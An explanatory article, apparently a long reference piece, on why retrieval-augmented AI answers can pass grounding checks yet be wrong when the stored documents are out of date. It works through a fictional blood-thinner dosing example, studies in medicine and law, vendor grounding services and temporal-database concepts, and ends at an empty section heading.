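# Grounding checks and out-of-date sources: why an answer can match its documents and still be wrong

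## How AI systems answer from stored documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for that question. They come from a stored collection, called the corpus, which the system's operator chooses, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines, a country's statutes or a company's terms of service. Many such systems add a grounding check, which automatically tests whether the retrieved documents support each claim in the answer. If they do, the answer is considered grounded. Developers adopted RAG largely because a language model's own knowledge is old and often unreliable on exact figures, but the documents in a corpus also go out of date.

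### What a model knows without documents

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text that ends at a certain date, called the training cutoff. The knowledge the model gains from training is called parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge does not include events after the cutoff until the developers train the model again.

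Models also stay in service long after their training cutoff. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* lists training data up to January 2026, a release on June 9, 2026 and retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027. By that retirement date, the model's newest training data will be more than sixteen months old. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a shorter gap before release, with a cutoff of June 2026 and a release on September 1, followed by at least a year of service.

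A model's training cutoff probably makes its knowledge look fresher than it is. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between older and newer versions of the same clinical guideline. Without retrieval, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, rather than holding steady until the cutoff and then dropping. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in training text than guidance that people have been citing for years.

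Recalling exact numbers is a separate problem. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, asked two open models for 503 figures in Norwegian law, all of which had taken effect by the start of 2025. One model got 14 right and the other 23. About 25 of each model's answers were earlier values of the same rule, and more than 400 were wrong in some other way. Both models were fairly small and ran with their reasoning mode off, so larger ones may well do better. Still, these results help explain why developers of legal products don't want to take a fee or a deadline from a model's memory.

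Laws amended after a model's training cutoff are the hardest case. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to the termination of a lease on grounds of hardship had to do so in a signed document. Since January 1, 2025, an email is enough. A model trained on the earlier law will tell the tenant that the email is invalid. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) put 115 questions of this kind to GPT-5.1. It reached the right outcome in 40% of them, but many have a yes-or-no answer, so some of the correct outcomes could be guesses. It never declined to answer, and none of its answers earned full marks for legal reasoning.

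### Retrieval as the remedy

Retraining a model every time a rule changes is expensive. The alternative is to keep changeable knowledge outside the model, in text that people can edit. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and described it as joining two memories, a parametric one inside the model and a "non-parametric" one, which in their case was a searchable copy of Wikipedia.

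They also tested whether replacing the copy of Wikipedia would update the system's answers. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model who held each office, once with the 2016 copy and once with the 2018 copy, without retraining anything between the two runs. When the copy and the office-holders came from the same year, the system was right about 70% of the time.

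Lewis and colleagues rightly offered this as an advantage of the design. Less often remembered are their mismatched runs, in which the document copy and the leaders came from different years. With the 2016 copy, the system named the 2018 leaders correctly in 4% of cases. A RAG system is roughly as up to date as its corpus, so updating the corpus tends to make its answers current, while leaving an old one in place tends to make them outdated.

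In the German study, Prior and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the relevant legal provisions, and correct outcomes rose from 40% to 83%. Letting the model search the web raised them only to 47%, which is a fair argument for using a curated corpus instead of the open internet. However, their retrieval system also had a date filter, which ordinary systems lack. It extracted the date of the events from the question and searched only the versions of the law in force on that date.

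### One question, step by step

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for its doctors. In January 2026 the pharmacy department collects the guidelines that the hospital follows, including a 2022 guideline on nelaxaban, a fictional blood thinner. It recommends 10 mg twice a day for patients with moderately reduced kidney function. In March 2026 the medical society that issued the guideline publishes a new version, which lowers the dose for these patients to 5 mg twice a day because too many of them had bled on the higher dose. Nobody updates the hospital's corpus.

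Revisions like this are routine. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues compiled 1,709 changes between successive versions of real clinical recommendations, and 152 of them altered a dose or a schedule (*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, 2026).

In January, software had prepared the corpus for searching by splitting each document into passages, since a whole guideline is too long to match against a single question. Designers choose the passage length. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, describe a system at a US police department that splits about 84 policy documents into 19,737 passages of about 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one).

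Next, an embedding model turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The police system uses 1,024 numbers per passage. The index consists of these embeddings, each with a pointer back to its passage. One entry in the hospital's index points to the passage about nelaxaban and the kidneys, which contains the 10 mg figure.

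In September 2026 a doctor asks for the maintenance dose of nelaxaban in a patient with moderately reduced kidney function. The same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, and the retriever, the search component, fetches the passages whose lists are closest to it. The number of passages it fetches is adjustable; Prior and colleagues used six, and the police system used twenty. The retriever correctly ranks the nelaxaban passage first because nothing else in the corpus is nearly as close to the question.

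The system then puts the question and the fetched passages in the model's input, typically with an instruction to answer only from the passages. The model answers that the dose is 10 mg twice a day, which matches the passage, and cites the guideline.

Such an instruction does not stop the model from using what it learned in training. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system still answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no fetched passage contained the answer. A claim in the output can therefore come from the documents or from training, and the reader can't tell which. Operators therefore add a grounding check, which looks in the passages for support for the answer's claims. In this example, the check finds the dose almost word for word, and the answer passes.

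The doctor sees the dose with a citation beside it. If she is careful, she opens the citation and finds a real guideline from a respected society, with the same dose as the answer, "10 mg twice a day". But the guideline is out of date, and the patient gets double the dose that the society now recommends.

The answer was wrong because a new guideline had replaced the old one in March, and no component had received that information. An engineer looking for a bug would not find one. The passage was intact, the search returned the best match in the corpus, the model copied the figure accurately, and the check correctly found that the text supported it.

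Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) measured the same failure in French tax law, with the dates reversed. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, they asked eleven models 209 questions about rates and thresholds that applied on some past date. One setup gave the models the correct article of the tax code, but only in its current wording. They say most legal AI products today search a corpus of this kind. The models answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, against 3.0% with no documents, and confidently cited a real article in a version that did not apply. The score was low partly because the researchers had kept almost exclusively questions whose answer is missing from the current text. When the models received the same article in the version for the right date, they scored 99.1%, which suggests that their errors with the current wording came from the document rather than from how they read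 it.

### Why similarity carries no date

The obvious repair is to add the 2026 guideline to the hospital's corpus. Unless someone also removes or marks the 2022 one, the index now holds two passages on the same dose, and the retriever has to rank them. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding *q* and a passage with embedding *d*, it is

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

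which comes to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The formula has two inputs, both made from text. Neither is a date. A passage might mention its year of issue, but that is one detail among several hundred words, and often the year stands only on the title page, which the splitting step has put in a different passage.

Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives the example of a company that changes a period in its policy from "30 days" to "60 days". A customer asks how long the period is. The question contains neither number, and the two versions of the passage are otherwise the same. Xu states that they are almost equally similar to the question. One will still rank slightly higher, for reasons unrelated to which version is in force.

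Xu asserts this without measuring it for that example, but other evidence supports it. In the police library, Baker and colleagues found one rule that sets a 20-hour minimum and another that sets 16 hours, and each was the other's nearest neighbour among all the passages. Two rules about when narcotics officers may wear uniform off duty also contradict each other, but they are worded quite differently, and neither was among the other's twenty closest passages. Successive versions of a document tend to share wording like the first pair, because an amendment usually leaves most of the text unchanged. For *TimelyRAG*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic collection of amended laws, policies and terms of service, and measured average similarities of 0.61 to 0.73 among the candidate documents. Most earlier test collections for time-sensitive questions scored around 0.35.

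On a synthetic set of versioned policies, Xu found that plain similarity search ranked the right passage first for 31% of questions and gave an outdated answer for 35%. Such sets are designed to make versions conflict, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in an ordinary corpus. Prior and colleagues worked with real German statutes, and accuracy dropped substantially when they switched off their date filter for a subset of the questions.

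Designers who want a document's date to affect its ranking have to add it separately. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes one method, a weighted sum of similarity (70%) and recency (30%), in which the recency score halves every 14 days. Even then, the newest relevant item was often not among the closest matches, so a system that reorders only its top few results can miss it. Recency is also a crude measure of validity, because a guideline from 2015 still applies if nobody has replaced it.

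### Why operators rely on the design

In law, Prior and colleagues call RAG the standard technique for giving a model fresh information without retraining it. They also cite a Thomson Reuters survey in which use of generative AI tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, with legal research among the most common purposes. The survey counts all such tools, whether or not they retrieve documents, so it only roughly indicates how many lawyers depend on stored documents.

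Organizations have practical reasons to want answers drawn from stored documents. A lawyer has to cite the provision behind a piece of advice. A hospital wants its assistant to repeat the guidance its own committees have approved, not whatever the model learned from the internet. A company's refund policy may exist only in its own files, so general training would not supply it. In each case, the operator can also control the documents and show them afterwards if an answer causes harm. A grounding check adds a result that the operator can log for every answer, which isn't available when a model answers from memory.

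In 2020, Lewis and colleagues suggested giving such a system a medical index, but cautioned that Wikipedia, or any other external source, will probably never be entirely factual. Even a source that was entirely correct when the operator collected it can become wrong as it ages. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *HoH* that developers adopted retrieval to fix outdated knowledge in models, yet outdated text is pervasive in the collections their systems search.

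The hospital's log entry for the nelaxaban answer reads "supported", meaning that the answer matches the documents. In January, that would have been good evidence that the dose was right. By September, the 2022 guideline was out of date, so the entry was evidence only that the assistant had quoted it accurately.

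## What a grounding check tests and what it leaves out

The word "supported" in the hospital's log has a fairly precise meaning, but it doesn't cover whether the passages are still correct. The researchers who formalised the underlying test acknowledged this limit. Companies that sell grounding checks are less careful, and some present a passed check as evidence that the answer is accurate.

### The "according to" test

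*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines attribution. A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the parts of a corpus that the system offers as its source, if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", where *s* is interpreted relative to a time *t*.

In the paper's main example, *P* is a Wikipedia paragraph about the musician George Harrison. It gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph never mentions his age, but a hearer can work it out from the two dates, so the statement passes.

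The time *t* matters for statements whose meaning depends on the date. Another of their examples is "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". The paragraph says he died on 29 November 2001, so the statement is attributable in 2021 but would not have been in 2010.

People can apply this test fairly consistently. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators and had five of them judge each output. Two annotators judging the same output agreed about 90% of the time on whether the source supported it.

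The definition deliberately leaves out whether the statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. They call verification against a source "necessary but not sufficient" for ensuring the quality of generated text. The nelaxaban answer shows why. "According to the 2022 guideline, the dose is 10 mg twice a day" was true in January 2026 and is still true in September, even if the medical society now recommends a different dose.

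### How companies and researchers apply it

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that runs such a test in under half a second. An operator sends it an answer and up to 200 source texts, which Google calls "facts". The service treats each sentence of the answer as one claim. A claim is grounded only if the facts wholly entail it, meaning that it must be true if they are. In one of Google's examples, the facts describe the film *Titanic*, and the answer includes the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". Winslet starred in it but Pitt did not, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported. The service also returns a score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of claims that the facts support. The *Titanic* answer, whose other sentence correctly names the director, gets 0.54.

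The service cannot tell whether the source texts are true, even though they are called "facts". A request contains the answer, the source texts and a few settings, but has no field for today's date or even the user's question. Operators can label each text with details such as its author or title, and these labels affect the result. For example, a text labelled "Wikipedia" supports the claim that Wikipedia calls Toronto the capital of Ontario better than it supports the claim that the provincial government calls it that. An operator could presumably add a year of issue in the same way. That might help the service check a claim about how old a guideline is, but it would not reveal that a newer guideline exists.

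*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of test to compare models on 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Other language models judge each response, labeling it "accurate" if the prompt and document support every claim that needs support, and "not accurate" otherwise. The model under test may not use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. A response that corrects an outdated document from memory would therefore be labeled "not accurate".

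The judges also make many mistakes. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared candidate judges for an updated version of the benchmark with human raters on 320 responses. The human raters considered about 79% of all the responses grounded, compared with 86% of those that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed and 89% of those that GPT-5 passed. A pass from either judge was therefore only modest evidence that the document supported everything in the response. The responses were long, and one small error counts as a failure. Newer judges are probably better.

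Cheng and colleagues also test models on recall from memory and on web search, using questions with stable answers. The memory test includes only facts that are fixed or tied to a stated time. For the search test, raters removed questions whose answers seemed likely to change within five years. These limits are sensible because a benchmark needs an answer key that lasts, but they make high scores weak evidence of how well a model handles changing facts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover "fast-changing information".

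Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar commercial service, with an optional preview feature that rewrites unsupported text to match the source. If the patient's name is Kevin in a medical summary but Jane in the source, the service changes Kevin to Jane, which is useful when the source is right.

### Grounded or not, true or not

An answer can be true or false whether or not the documents support it, which gives four combinations. The table shows them for nelaxaban, whose recommended dose fell from 10 mg to 5 mg in March 2026 while the hospital's corpus stayed the same.

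| | True when the doctor asks | False when the doctor asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | In January, the assistant answers "10 mg". The 2022 guideline is in force. | In September, the assistant answers "10 mg". A new guideline has replaced the 2022 one. |
| **Not grounded** | In September, the assistant answers "5 mg", which the model learned in training. | In September, the assistant answers "20 mg", which no guideline has ever recommended. |

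The check tests whether an answer matches the guideline, but the doctor needs to know whether the dose is correct. In January this difference hardly matters because the corpus is current. An answer of 10 mg is right and passes, while 5 mg is wrong and fails. In March the correct dose changes but the guideline in the corpus does not, so the check wrongly passes the outdated dose and wrongly flags the current one.

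A model could well know the current dose if its training data ran to June 2026, three months after the new guideline. But if it answered "5 mg" from memory, the hospital's check would flag the correct answer as a likely fabrication.

Sources that aren't out of date can also produce these mismatches. A document can be wrong from the day someone writes it, and a true statement can fail the check because the source doesn't mention it. When Rashkin and colleagues had annotators compare news articles with summaries taken from the journalists' own highlights, only 54% of the summaries they could interpret were fully attributable to the article. One summary added a fact missing from the article, that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its division. The journalist probably assumed that readers of the sports pages already knew. An operator who sees "5 mg" flagged therefore has little reason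 to suspect the guideline.

### When a correction makes a true answer false

Automatic correction can go wrong by leaving out the source's date, as in one of Microsoft's own examples. A bank's customer asks, "What is the current interest rate?" and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service flags the 5% and changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%."

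In July 2024, the correction is an improvement. But suppose the customer asks in December 2026, after the bank has raised the rate to 5%. Then the model's original answer was true and the correction made it false. If the rate has instead fallen to 4%, both answers are wrong, but the corrected one passes the check. The corrected answer is right only if the rate is still 4.5%, and nothing in the request shows whether it is.

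The correction also drops the words "As of July 2024", which turns a statement that stays true however the rate later moves into a claim about today's rate. The source equally supports "As of July 2024, the interest rate was 4.5%", and a customer who saw that date might have wondered whether the rate had changed since. Microsoft presumably simplified the example for its documentation, but it introduces the example as a case where answers must match "the most recent and accurate information available".

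In another of its examples, the answer names SuperWidget v2.1 as the latest product, the source names v2.2, and the service changes the answer to v2.2. If the answer were current and the source out of date, the service would replace the current version number with the old one.

On a strict reading, Rashkin's definition would catch the interest-rate error. If *t* is December 2026, "The interest rate is 4.5%" is a claim about that month, and a careful hearer would not affirm it based on a source that covers only July 2024. The annotation instructions also favour this reading, since annotators must add no assumptions of their own and must mark an output as not fully attributable if it lacks important context. By this standard, the source supports neither the model's 5% nor the corrected 4.5%.

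But the strict reading works only because the source contains a date. If the source read only "The interest rate is 4.5%," a hearer in December 2026 would readily affirm that, according to the source, the rate is 4.5%. The definition assigns a time to the statement but not to the source, so the hearer has no source date to compare with *t*. Undated passages are probably common in RAG systems, since splitting a document often separates a passage from the title page.

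A visible date doesn't show whether a guideline is still current. "As of July 2024" limits a sentence to one moment, but a guideline is meant to apply until someone replaces it. A doctor in September 2026 who knows that the nelaxaban guideline dates from 2022 can still reasonably take it as current advice. A check that rejected every claim from an older document would also reject much of the hospital's valid guidance. The doctor needs to know whether a replacement exists, and that information is in the 2026 guideline, which the corpus doesn't contain.

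### The argument from a passed check to a true answer

People who rely on a grounding check for safety are implicitly using an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every claim in the answer follows from the retrieved documents.
2. What those documents state is true now.
3. Therefore, every claim in the answer is true now.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. But the check tests only one premise, that the answer follows from the documents. No component of an ordinary RAG system tests the other, that the documents are true now. Even a perfect judge model would pass the outdated nelaxaban answer, because it does follow from the 2022 guideline.

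The designers of these checks never promised that an answer that passes is true. Rashkin and colleagues said that verification against a source is not enough. Microsoft tells users to make sure that their sources are accurate and up to date, particularly in healthcare, and to use the most recent ones in finance. The software compares the answer with the documents, and the operator is responsible for the documents. This division of labour is reasonable, because Microsoft can't know which guidelines a hospital follows or which of them a medical society replaced last month.

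Elsewhere on the same page, Microsoft claims more than this. It says the function "helps verify the accuracy of medical answers and advice" that AI systems give to clinicians and patients, and that in education it can confirm that answers are "factually accurate". Google also claims more when it describes its support score as a sign of a response's "overall accuracy". Jacovi and colleagues use the label "accurate" too, but they define it as accuracy relative to a given document, not to the world.

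Microsoft's claim about medical answers holds only for operators who have already made sure that their documents are true and current. The page recommends this near the end, as a best practice, but doesn't explain how to do it. Microsoft could fairly have claimed that catching fabricated doses reduces the risk of medical errors, but comparing two texts can't verify that a medical answer is accurate. A hospital manager who read only the medical use case could easily conclude that nobody needs to check whether the guidelines are current.

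### The NICE query system

*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the UK's main developer of clinical guidelines, to answer questions. The researchers downloaded NICE's documents on 16 July 2025, selected the 300 most comprehensive guidelines and split them into 10,195 passages. For each question, they gave the model the ten best-matching passages and told it to use nothing else.

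They then measured "faithfulness", another name for a grounding check. A judge model, GPT-4.1-Mini, assessed how far the passages supported the claims in each answer. The researchers drew the 70 test questions from the same guidelines. With retrieval, five models scored between 0.983 and 0.995 out of 1. Without retrieval or web search, scores ranged from 0.348 to 0.596. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.883 when it could search NICE's website instead.

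These are good results for what they measure, since the system found the right passages and the models kept closely to them. Errors by the judge caused some of the small shortfall. In an answer about thyroid tests, it misread the guideline because of its indentation and marked a supported claim as unsupported. The low scores without retrieval are harder to interpret. Lewis, Thio and colleagues attribute them to hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, and that may explain much of the gap. But a true claim that doesn't appear in the NICE passages would also lower the score.

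An answer can also get full marks for faithfulness while leaving out necessary details, if the documents support everything it does include. Seven National Health Service clinicians rated the answers to the same 70 questions. They gave GPT-4.1 an average accuracy of 98.7%, but each clinician still marked an average of one of its answers as unsafe. For another model, o4-mini, the average was three. The main cause was missing detail, such as an incomplete list of criteria for cancer screening.

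None of these scores can show whether the guidance is current, because the questions, reference answers and passages all came from the July 2025 download. If someone reran the automatic evaluation in July 2028 with the same corpus, the faithfulness score should again be about 0.99, even though NICE will almost certainly have revised some of the 300 guidelines. The calculation doesn't use the date or NICE's current recommendations. A panel of clinicians might spot an outdated recommendation in 2028 if they knew about the change, but in 2025 they could have found few because the corpus was new.

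Lewis, Thio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that the system "cannot verify the facts it retrieves" and would repeat an error in a NICE guideline. They note that revised guidelines are easy to add to the database, and they call for continuous validation of the documents before anyone uses such a system in a clinic. Their prototype could do without this process because it was not used with patients, but a hospital that copied the design and cited the 0.99 as evidence of safety would need it.

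### A stricter meaning of "grounded" in law

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) define groundedness in a way that an outdated source cannot satisfy. In *Hallucination-Free?*, they put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools and scored correctness separately from groundedness. A response is correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question. A correct response is grounded if it supports its key claims with valid references to relevant legal documents. It is "misgrounded" if it misinterprets its source or cites one that does not apply.

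Magesh and colleagues count an answer as grounded only if it is supported by the law that governs the question. They point out that this differs from usage in computer science, where an answer can be grounded even if the documents are irrelevant or inaccurate. By their standard, an answer that restates an overruled case as current law fails, even if it matches the case word for word. They count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and the three tools they tested hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions.

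Some of these errors involved law that courts had overturned. Lexis+ AI, a product of the legal publisher LexisNexis, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* rather than *Casey*. *Reynolds* is a later case that describes *Casey*, and no court had overturned it. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* reports that *Reynolds* appeared in the tool's citation list with a positive symbol from Shepard's, LexisNexis's service for showing whether a case is still good law.

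The symbol was correct because *Reynolds* itself was still good law, but its description of the *Casey* standard was outdated. A label on a whole document can't catch this kind of error. A grounding check would probably have passed the answer too, since *Reynolds* does describe that standard.

In another response, Lexis+ AI stated that police may search parts of a car without a warrant if the driver can't produce identification. It relied on a Californian decision, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* It also described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state-owned land as valid law, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court struck the ban down. A grounding check with the full text of these decisions should detect the contradiction. But RAG systems work with passages, and judges usually summarise the old rule before they reject it.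 If the check received only the summary, it might well pass the answer.

Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, and the products have changed since. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online legal research journal LLRX, advises caution with the study because it appears to cover older versions. The error rates may therefore be out of date, but the distinction between the two meanings of "grounded" still applies.

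The legal standard takes much more work to apply because someone has to know which law governs each question. Magesh and colleagues therefore scored every response by hand. When another rater independently scored 48 of the responses, the labels matched 85% of the time. Google's check takes less than half a second because it uses only the answer and the source texts. To automate the legal standard, a developer would also need a reliable record of which rules are still in force, down to the individual passage.

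## What it means for a document to be out of date

A record of which rules are in force needs a start date for each rule and, once someone replaces it, an end date. The time between the two is the rule's validity interval. Few documents in a corpus show when their own interval ends, and the dates they do show usually record something else.

### The validity interval

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, where a once-correct answer later became wrong. For 50 of them, they verified the period *I* in which the old document remained valid, and defined a function of the date *t*:

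$$g(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \in I \\ 0 & \text{if } t \notin I \end{cases}$$

A document is stale for a question about time *t* when *g(t)* = 0. The same text can therefore be right for a question about one time and stale for a question about another.

Suppose the medical society published its two nelaxaban guidelines on June 1, 2022 and March 10, 2026. The two doses then have these intervals:

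$$I_{10\text{ mg}} = [\text{June 1, 2022},\ \text{March 10, 2026}) \qquad I_{5\text{ mg}} = [\text{March 10, 2026},\ \infty)$$

The round bracket excludes the end date, so exactly one dose applies on any date. The infinity sign means only that nobody has replaced the 5 mg dose yet. The 10 mg passage is valid on March 9 and stale on March 10, although its wording hasn't changed.

The date *t* is the date the question is about, which is usually the date someone asks it. A doctor who asks for the dose in September 2026 means the dose as of September, but a lawyer who asks then whether a prescription from January met the accepted standard means the standard as of January. The 2022 guideline is the right document for the lawyer because January falls outside the 2026 guideline's interval. A document that is too new for the question is stale too, and using it is the same mistake as using one that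 is too old. Models made this mistake in the French tax study when they answered questions about past years from the current code.

Many documents go out of date when a body entitled to replace a rule does so. The old document normally gives no sign of this. For example, one NICE guideline has a notice, under *Update information*, that it "updates and replaces" two others, from 2003 and 2005. An operator whose corpus holds only the older two could read them in full without learning that NICE had replaced them.

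### The dates on a document

The nelaxaban example involves at least six kinds of date, which people often confuse. The timeline adds a few details to the example.

| When | What happens | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A large study finds too much bleeding on 10 mg | Change in the evidence |
| February 2024 | The society's panel runs its last search for studies | Last evidence search |
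| January 2026 | The hospital loads the 2022 guideline | Ingestion into the corpus |
| March 10, 2026 | The society publishes the new guideline, which applies at once | Publication and entry into force of the new version, replacement of the old one |
| October 2026 | The society checks the new guideline and changes nothing | Last review |
| November 2026 | The society publishes a leaflet that explains the guideline to patients | Publication of the leaflet |

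A patient who picks up the leaflet in December 2026 has a document published only a month earlier. But the search behind it dates from February 2024, 33 months before publication, so the leaflet probably leaves out any study that came out after that.

These gaps are common. Hellbrecht, Könsgen and colleagues (2025), in *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*, traced 49 patient versions back to their source guidelines. The median time was 25 months from literature search to guideline and 7.5 months from guideline to patient version. The full process from search to patient version took a median of 36 months and a maximum of 83. Most of the producers they interviewed still considered the patient versions up to date.

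A document can be out of date on the day it is published. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 systematic reviews, which collect and assess the studies on a question, and found a median of eight months between the last search for studies and publication. It also cites an earlier analysis in which 7% of reviews were out of date when they were published, because research that changed their conclusions had come out after the search. A system that added one of those reviews to its sources immediately would still have been relying on an out-of-date document.

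Readers often can't tell when the evidence behind a document was last searched. Only 47% of the 300 reviews gave the search date in the abstract. Among 21 guidelines on low back pain, 38% gave no search date, according to *Are clinical practice guidelines for low back pain interventions of high quality*. The US Institute of Medicine asks guideline publishers to state the publication date, the date of the evidence review and the planned date of the next one, as the *Guide to clinical practice guidelines* reports. Stating these dates would be a clear improvement, but the planned review date is only a guess at when the advice will need changing. *When should clinical guidelines be updated?* (Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues, 2001) points out that it can fall too early in a slow-moving field and too late in a fast-moving one.

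A document's "last updated" date is probably its most misleading one. NICE's *Updating guideline recommendations* describes "refreshing", in which staff amend a recommendation without changing its intent or reviewing the evidence, for example to fix a cross-reference or correct an organisation's name. A search tool that favours recently modified files would rank the refreshed guideline above one with newer evidence. Labels inside a document can also differ from its update date. NICE's *Update information* for another guideline describes changes made in September 2022 to reflect new evidence, but the guideline marks them "[2021]".

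Laws often take effect months after they are published. The German rule on objecting by email, for example, did not apply before 2025, even if a corpus already contained its wording. An operator who updates a corpus very promptly can therefore give users a rule that doesn't apply yet.

### When a fact holds and when a database records it

Database researchers settled on terms for this problem in the 1990s. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as the time when it is true in the reality the database models. Its transaction time is the time when it is current in the database and a user can retrieve it.

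The 10 mg dose has a valid time from June 2022 to March 2026. Its transaction time in the hospital's corpus began in January 2026 and has not ended, so the two periods overlap for only about two months.

A table that stores both when a fact was true and when it was recorded is "bitemporal". The hospital would want one after the overdose, because an investigator would ask what the right dose was in September and what dose the assistant's documents listed at the time. If the pharmacy overwrites the old guideline with the new one, it can still show the right dose but loses the evidence of what the documents listed.

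Jensen and colleagues note that the system generates transaction times automatically, while users usually have to supply valid times. That probably explains why an operator can often tell when a file entered the corpus but not when its content stopped being true. *Introduction to Temporal Database Research* states that all facts have a valid time by definition, but a database may not record it, sometimes because nobody knows it. Xu proposes storing both kinds of date with every passage, along with the date it was last validated and a pointer to any passage that supersedes it. These fields are easy to add, but someone still has to fill them in, and a language model may not use them properly even then.

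### Source delay and copy delay

Let *e* be the date when the evidence or the rules change, *r* the date when the publisher revises its document, and *c* the date when the revision reaches the corpus. The total delay is

$$c - e = \underbrace{(r - e)}_{\text{source delay}} + \underbrace{(c - r)}_{\text{copy delay}}$$

For nelaxaban, the source delay lasted 26 months, from January 2024 to March 2026. By September 2026, the copy delay had reached six months and was still growing.

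The operator controls only the copy delay. If the hospital had copied the society's website every night, its doctors would have seen the 5 mg dose on March 11, and the patient in September would have been fine. But a patient treated in the summer of 2025 would still have received 10 mg, from a perfect copy of the current guideline, more than a year after the bleeding study. Better software would not shorten those 26 months unless the hospital also followed the research itself.

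Some of the source delay comes from the steps that make guidelines trustworthy. NICE puts drafts out for consultation for up to six weeks. Shekelle, Woolf and colleagues (2012), in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, warn that peer review and journal production can delay a finished guideline by a year or more, by which time new studies may have made it obsolete. *Updated recommendations*, an assessment of NICE guidelines, explains that frequent changes make recommendations hard to put into practice, which gives publishers a reason to hold back updates. The ideal source delay is therefore probably not zero, but 26 months is hard to defend when the dose in question causes bleeding.

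NICE's manual gives a small example of copy delay. In May 2025, its chapter *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate* described how NICE checks its guidelines. By June 2026, NICE had replaced that text with a sentence directing readers to a separate guide. A corpus built from the 2025 manual would still return the old chapter.

### Changes other than new evidence

So far the change that ended an interval has been a study about bleeding. Shekelle and colleagues list six situations that might require a guideline update, and several have little to do with new studies:

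1. The balance of benefits and harms shifts. Carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a narrowed artery in the neck, became much safer over 30 years, which strengthened the case for it in selected patients.
2. Different outcomes come to matter. Earlier guidelines often left out quality of life.
3. New treatments become available.
4. Current practice improves. A guideline written to correct a common failing has less to do once doctors have stopped making the mistake.
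5. People value the outcomes differently.
6. The health system has more or less money to spend.

A guideline can go out of date when values or resources change, even if every clinical finding stays the same. Suppose a guideline reserves nelaxaban for patients who can't take a cheaper drug, and then nelaxaban's patent expires and its price drops by 90%. The restriction no longer makes sense. Similarly, if patients come to fear a stroke much more than a bleed, a panel could reasonably recommend a different dose from the same data.

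Such changes are hard to track. Shekelle and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had systematically studied how the values placed on outcomes change over time. They also doubted that one general policy could cover changes in resources, because health systems judge affordability differently. In its 2025 chapter, NICE included policy, infrastructure, legislation and costs among its checks. An operator who monitors only medical journals would miss most of these changes.

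### Errors that resemble staleness

If a finding was false from the start and the journal later retracts the paper, the finding's validity interval is empty. The retraction ends only the finding's acceptance. People often call such a paper stale too, and it does similar damage in a corpus, but the difference matters when someone reviews past answers. The assistant's 10 mg answer was right when it gave it in January 2026, whereas an answer drawn from a false finding was always wrong, even before anyone suspected a problem.

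A document can also be current but written for somewhere else. A Norwegian fee is no use to someone applying in Sweden, and downloading the latest version of the regulation won't help. To fix this, an operator needs to label each document with its country as well as its dates.

### Partial and disputed replacement

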